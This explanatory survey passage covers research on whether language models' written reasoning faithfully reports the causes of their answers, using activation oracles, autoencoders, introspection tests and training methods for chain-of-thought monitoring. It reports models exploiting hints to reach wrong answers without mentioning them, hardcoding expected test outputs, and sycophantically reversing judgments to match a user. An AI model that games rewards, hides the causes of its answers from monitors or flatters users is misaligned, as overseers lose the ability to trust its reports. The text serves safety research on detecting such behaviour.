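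Other weaknesses seem easier to fix. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, and for the last 50 training steps, they also rewarded claims that a judge could confirm. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward from the start, the explanations became vague, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. Longer training kept improving some scores but lowered others, including how often an explanation named a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction improved.

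### Asking questions about activations

A natural language autoencoder writes whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced the name. The oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, if a hidden system prompt told the model to discuss quantum mechanics, they can ask the oracle what the model is going to discuss. They also train it on yes/no classification and on predicting the words before or after an activation.

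Oracles take less compute to train than natural language autoencoders. Training an oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 took 90 processor-hours on the H200. The reinforcement learning for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B's autoencoder took 576 processor-hours on the somewhat less powerful H100.

Training on known answers ties the oracle's words more firmly to their ordinary meanings, since "banana" would count as a wrong answer. But nobody knows the right answers to the most interesting questions, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. For those, researchers have to hope that the oracle's training on other questions carries over. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles gave confident, made-up answers. They consider an unprompted mention of Russian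 in an autoencoder's explanation better evidence than a yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, ask again with the two options reversed, and average the results. This cancels a bias toward the last option but not other effects of the wording.

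A correct answer can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. If the prompt reads like an exam, the oracle may infer that the model suspects a test, even if the model has not drawn that conclusion. Natural language autoencoders have the same weakness, because the verbalizer is a language model that can draw its own inferences.

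Oracles can also give vague or incomplete answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test of oracles for Qwen3 in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

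Oracles don't clearly beat autoencoders at describing activations in general. Denamganaï asked an oracle for Gemma 3 12B to "Describe this text" and used its answers in the test with true and false statements. The gain was 19%, compared with about 25% for the autoencoder. The oracle might do better in its normal use, because it was trained on other kinds of questions and on three layers that didn't include the one he read.

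### Can models report states planted in them?

A simpler approach is to ask the model about its internal state, but its answer may be only a plausible guess. To tell the two apart, Lindsey's October 2025 paper on introspective awareness steered a model towards a chosen concept, such as text in capital letters, while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report that it noticed something and name the concept. This is a stricter test than naming alone, because steering towards a concept makes a model more likely to write about it anyway.

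At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms. A report of a planted thought is therefore quite informative, but a denial tells a researcher very little. If a planted state is as likely as not beforehand, a denial lowers its probability only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

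Planted states are also stronger and more isolated than most causes of an ordinary decision. A hint or a candidate's name, for example, may only slightly affect many small choices. And a model that can detect a concept in its activations can't necessarily report how the concept affected its answer, which an explanation of the answer would have to include.

In 2026, Bazzani and Mossing adapted the experiment to test whether a natural language autoencoder could name the planted state instead. They planted 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. An autoencoder trained on layer 24 named them more reliably when reading layer 12 or 18 than layer 24, even though it had never trained on the earlier layers. The version that reads many layers at once was even more sensitive. A planted concept can therefore be easier to read at one depth than at another, which may also limit what a model can report about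 itself.

They also found that explanations can reveal information that occurs naturally in text but that the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. Across 32 ways of asking, it was nearly always more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than the original text. The information must have been in the activations, since the verbalizer saw nothing else, but Qwen3-8B didn't make full use of it when it answered from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so the advantage of reading activations may shrink as models improve.

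## Training and testing written reasoning as a report of its causes

Translating activations doesn't change the chain of thought itself, but researchers have also tried to train models to state in their own text what caused their answers. Most of these methods make models mention influences more often, but this increase can have several explanations. Suppose a model that used to follow a professor's hint without mentioning it now writes "I'm going with the professor's view". The sentence may report an influence that works as it did before. Training may instead have changed how the model reaches its answer, so that the hint now acts through that sentence. Or the model may have learned to write that phrase whenever a prompt contains a professor, whether or not the professor's opinion affected the answer.

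Counting how often a model mentions influences that did not affect its answer will show whether the mention is an empty phrase. Determining whether training made the report more accurate or changed the computation it describes requires intervening on the text or the activations, and only some of the studies include such an intervention.

### Rewarding text that predicts behaviour

One method uses the model's own behaviour as the answer key. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, run a model on a question with a cue and again without it. A second model, the simulator, sees the cued question, the written reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model answers without the cue. The text scores

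F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

where x, r and y are the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, x′ is the question without the cue, y′ is the model's actual answer to it, and g is the simulator's prediction. If the text scores 0, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the cue's influence. Training then makes texts that score 1 more likely and texts that score 0 less likely. A text that blames a cue which made no difference will tend to score 0 too, because it leads the simulator to predict a change that didn't happen.

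Hase and Potts trained on about 1,000 questions per dataset with six kinds of cue and tested on six others. The method worked best for GPT-OSS-120B on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator detected 87% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer, up from 12% before training, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. A simulator given only the answers did about as well as it had before training, so the improvement came from the written reasoning.

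To measure transfer, Hase and Potts combine the two error rates into one score:

G = √( recall × (1 − false alarm rate) )

On cues left out of Qwen3-235B's training, G rose from 35% to 70%. But this improvement seems to depend on the cue recommending an answer. When the cue instead marked an option as incorrect, G rose only from 53% to 57%. Training on cues also didn't help with more general changes to a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Training directly on those changes made the model's answers about 2 points more predictable. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming more consistent, and the text contributed nothing.

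One of the paper's examples shows why it is hard to tell what the training changed. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned her opinion, wrote that the act was minor and answered no, as if it had judged the question on its merits. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

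The new text lets a reader predict the answer without the cue, which is what the training rewards. But it also argues for yes and then reverses itself in one sentence, so that sentence may now affect the answer in a way no sentence did before. A simple test would be to delete it and let the model continue. Hase and Potts evaluate behaviour, not internal features, so their results are good evidence that the report is more informative but don't show whether the computation behind it has changed. A monitor can tolerate that uncertainty, but someone who had mapped the model's features before the training would have to map them again.

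### Fine-tuning before the model learns to cheat

Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded for following hints to wrong answers learned to do so almost always but hardly ever mentioned it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried to prevent this omission by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples with two cues before such training began. When a cue had changed the answer without being mentioned, Claude Sonnet 4 made minimal edits to the reasoning the model had written when the cue was absent, so that it named the cue and ended in the cued answer. When the cue had made no difference, the training text did not attribute the answer to it.

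On five other cues, the mention rate rose from 8% to 43%. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers matching a set of cues, including these five, and gave no reward for mentioning them. After this training, the fine-tuned model's mention rate was 94%, compared with 11% for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. Both models followed the cues nearly every time, so the fine-tuned model exploited a cue without mentioning it in about 6% of its answers, compared with 88% for the other model.

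Surprisingly, mentions became more common even though nothing rewarded them. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes about cues learns the exploit more easily through its text. That would be a change in the computation, but they didn't test this explanation by editing the text or looking at activations.

The 94% figure also overstates how well the method works. Once every answer follows the cue, a model that always writes "I notice I have a hint" will always be right. Earlier in the reinforcement learning, when some answers still ignored the cue, the average of the rates of correct mentions and correct silences peaked at 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. It later fell to 57%. The statements also became vaguer, and most still mentioned the hint but no longer gave the answer that the model's own analysis favoured. So the fine-tuning taught the model to report the hint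 fairly selectively, but the later training made much of that reporting habitual.

Such methods may partly change a model's general readiness to acknowledge cues. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared four ways of building a steering direction for this purpose. They had similar effects, even though one method's objective mentioned no particular cue.

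### Making the answer depend on the text

Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the model learns from it. After a model writes a solution, reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. In the variant they call CoT Gradient, only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to that adjustment. Another variant prevents training from strengthening attention from answer tokens to the prompt. Both are meant to discourage the shortcut from prompt to answer.

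They trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Then they changed the guessed number, either in the prompt or in the written reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the probabilities of the answer. If T is the shift from changing the text and P the shift from changing the prompt, then

routing = (|T| − |P|) / (|T| + |P|)

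runs from −1, where only the prompt matters, to 1, where only the text does. Under ordinary training it became more and more negative. With CoT Gradient it stayed near or above zero. This is direct evidence that the training changed the route to the answer, which the other methods for improving the chain of thought don't provide.

It is less certain that the written reasoning became a better report of its causes. In the arithmetic experiment, a text counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. A model could therefore pass by presenting the professor's guess as its own calculation, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku presented 0.8 as a cosine. The code experiments are more convincing. Models could pass the visible tests by hardcoding a table of the expected outputs, and ordinary training produced such tables with almost no trace of them in the reasoning. With CoT Gradient, the models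 still cheated, but code for the table often appeared in the reasoning first, where a reader would recognize it.

Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only at the test. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training did. But when it followed a hint, its written reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly around 90% of the time. Explicit acknowledgments held steady during this training, while both measures declined under ordinary training. This is some of the better evidence of transfer, since the model saw no hints in training.

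### Training models to explain their own computations

The methods so far judge a text by the model's behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead checked the text against experiments on the model's activations. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result in words. In another task, the copy had to predict how removing a hint would change the original model's answer.

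| Model that gave the explanation | Result of replacing activations, exactly right | Result of removing the hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of their shoppers with outsiders, but here the insider did better. The advantage may have little to do with being the same model. In a third task, describing what individual features respond to, Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself, so having similar activations seems to be enough. A copy can also answer the question about the hint without observing any mechanism, by working out what it would say if the hint weren't there.

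The explanations describe a frozen original and come in a separate answer, so they are not chains of thought. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether such explanations keep up when the model itself changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions like "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using its original behaviour as the key, and added a penalty for moving away from that behaviour:

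L = (error in the explanations) + λ · KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The behaviour drifted anyway. When this drift made the old and new explanations differ, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, although all its training labels described its old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many layers and positions and compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the decision and the report come to share a mechanism, which none of the chain-of-thought methods has shown. But each model learned about only one kind of cue and answered without written reasoning. The question also names the cue, and answering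 whether a hint would matter is easier than mentioning the hint unprompted in a long solution.

### Reports that nobody trained

A model can also learn to report accurately without training on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of invented characters, for example which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had five random weights for attributes such as noise and price. The model saw only the choices and couldn't have worked out the weights from common sense.

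At an early checkpoint, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only weakly with those behind its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Between the two checkpoints, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model, and each version reported its preferences better than a version with later layers trained too. This supports the idea that a model can't report a cause that appears too late in the forward pass.

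They also compared the trained weights that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. To check this causally, they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer weights than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score doesn't prove that an individual model reports inaccurately. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right reasons through a process unrelated to the one behind its choices.

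Direct training on such reports also transfers somewhat. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), it raised the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 on choices that the researchers had not trained it to make in any particular way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring the decision. Atkinson and colleagues' results don't exclude this, because a single stored fact could influence both the choice and the report. Such a fact would be enough for a mapping, as long as changing it changed both.

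### How to test a proposed mapping

None of these studies traces a feature from the activations, through a sentence in the chain of thought, to a decision, and then repeats the test in another setting. But together they suggest what such a test should include. For example, a model might review code changes and approve or reject them. A researcher might propose that one of its features represents "the author wants this approved", and that when this feature drives an approval, the chain of thought will include a sentence giving the author's wishes as a reason.

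The researchers should specify in advance the direction, its layer, the dictionary it came from, and a rule for what counts as a match in the written reasoning. "The author would like this merged today" shouldn't count, because it mentions the wish without giving it as a reason.

Next they need to know in which cases the feature is causal. For each code change, they could run the model 50 times normally and 50 times with the feature ablated, and compare the approval rates. They should also ablate random directions of equal size and an unrelated feature that is equally active, and call the feature causal only where ablating it clearly changes the approval rate more than these controls do. If they use a sparse autoencoder, they also need a run that decodes the activation with nothing changed. Interventions on the text need controls too. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of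 the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour, so it compared partial reasoning with neutral filler and found that the remaining dependence on content was real but modest.

The mentions have to come from the normal runs, since steering or ablation may alter the wording directly. Whoever scores them, human or model, shouldn't know which cases were causal. If the model was trained against one judge, a different judge should score them.

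Another test is whether ablating the feature makes the sentence rarer, although a bias towards certain phrases can look like a report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) planted concepts in small models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The planting made "yes" more likely, but to the same extent for factual questions whose correct answer was no. Across 40 settings, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999. In the code example, the researchers should therefore also count how often a few unrelated sentences appear. If they can't intervene on activations, they can use the design from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which removes or adds evidence in the prompt and records how much the model's forecast and an internal probe's output change. If the forecast shifts but the chain of thought stays the same, the chain of thought has omitted something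 that affected the forecast.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the vocabulary of a chain of thought with a readout of the model's internal states, and finds that the two develop more similarly in faithful cases. A similarity score for the whole text might flag a suspicious chain of thought, but it won't identify the cause that the text leaves out.

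Finally, the researchers have to repeat everything with new samples of the same code changes, on other tasks, in other models, and with a dictionary trained from a different random seed. If a training method produced the mapping, they should also rerun the training, because *Why2Speak* found that results varied considerably between runs of reinforcement learning.

### What the numbers would mean

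Suppose the test shows that a matching sentence appears in 70% of the cases where the feature is causal and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. How far a reader can trust a mention then depends on the base rate b, the share of decisions in which the feature is causal:

P(C | M) = 0.7b / ( 0.7b + 0.1(1 − b) )

If the base rate is 5%, the feature is causal in 50 of 1,000 reviews. The sentence appears in 35 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950, so a mention correctly indicates that the feature was causal in 35 of 130 cases, or about 27%. At a base rate of 50%, with the same mapping, a mention is correct about 88% of the time.

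Now the team moves the model from reviewing code to reviewing expense claims, and the 70% falls to 40%.

| Base rate | Mention rate when causal | Chance that a mention is right | Chance that the feature was causal although the text is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 27% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

At a base rate of 50%, a mention of the cause is still right 80% of the time, so a team that only follows up on mentions might not notice the change. But the absence of a mention is now weaker evidence that the cause was absent, because the text omits the cause in 60% of the cases where it should appear, up from 30%.

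Estimates of how common the problem is break as well. If m is the share of all texts with a mention, someone who trusts the old rates will calculate

b = (m − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10)

On expense claims with a true base rate of 50%, m is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 25%, and the formula gives b = 25%. The author's wishes would seem to sway half as many decisions as they do, and the team might well credit the last round of safety training for the low estimate.

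Detecting the drop requires new causal tests on the new task, which take many runs. If 5% of decisions are causal cases, finding 100 of them means testing about 2,000 decisions. At 100 runs per decision, that is 200,000 runs before any controls. A mention rate of 70% estimated from those 100 cases would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 70% from 40% but not from 65%.

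### What kind of reliability is attainable

The most ambitious goal, a complete translation of the model's internals into prose, is probably out of reach, and a reader would gain little from it. The best support for it is how quickly models learn to describe themselves. In Li, Guo and colleagues' test of feature descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training features, so more data and better tools might cover most of what a model represents. But there may be no single correct account to translate, and a good reconstruction wouldn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean. Even a translation that was complete relative to one dictionary would make the few causes a reader cares about hard to find among thousands that hardly matter.

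A mapping for a few chosen features is much more realistic. At the rates Hase and Potts report for SNLI, 87% and at most 3%, a mention of a cue would be correct at least 60% of the time even if the cue mattered in only 5% of cases. That would be accurate enough to select transcripts for a person to review. However, these figures concern cues in the prompt, and nobody has obtained comparable ones for internal features. Someone also has to choose the features in advance, and the trouble with cues that argue against an option shows that a mapping can fail even on cases close to the training data.

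A further objection is that anyone who can find the feature could monitor it directly and ignore the text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before it had written a word, and did so as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought. This objection is strong for a company monitoring its own model, but weaker for a customer who sees only the text. Probes also often fail on new kinds of question. Since probes and written reasoning are likely to fail in different cases, it makes sense to use both and investigate when they disagree.

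The third possibility is to rely only on results that the model must write down to complete the task. This has the strongest basis because it follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on the model tending to report its reasons. Turpin and colleagues likewise conclude that if a cheating exploit is too complicated to carry out without writing, its absence from the text is evidence that the model isn't using it.

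But the guarantee doesn't make the text readable or reveal a steady preference, and it may no longer hold when a new version of the model finds a shorter method. It also doesn't identify which steps are forced. When Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the text at steps where their measure of the internal answer had stopped changing, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

For causes that matter to oversight, the best of these goals is therefore to map a few features onto the written reasoning, provided that researchers treat each result as valid only for the model version and tasks they tested. The features to start with are those whose effects require planning, because the demands of the task then support a trained habit of reporting.
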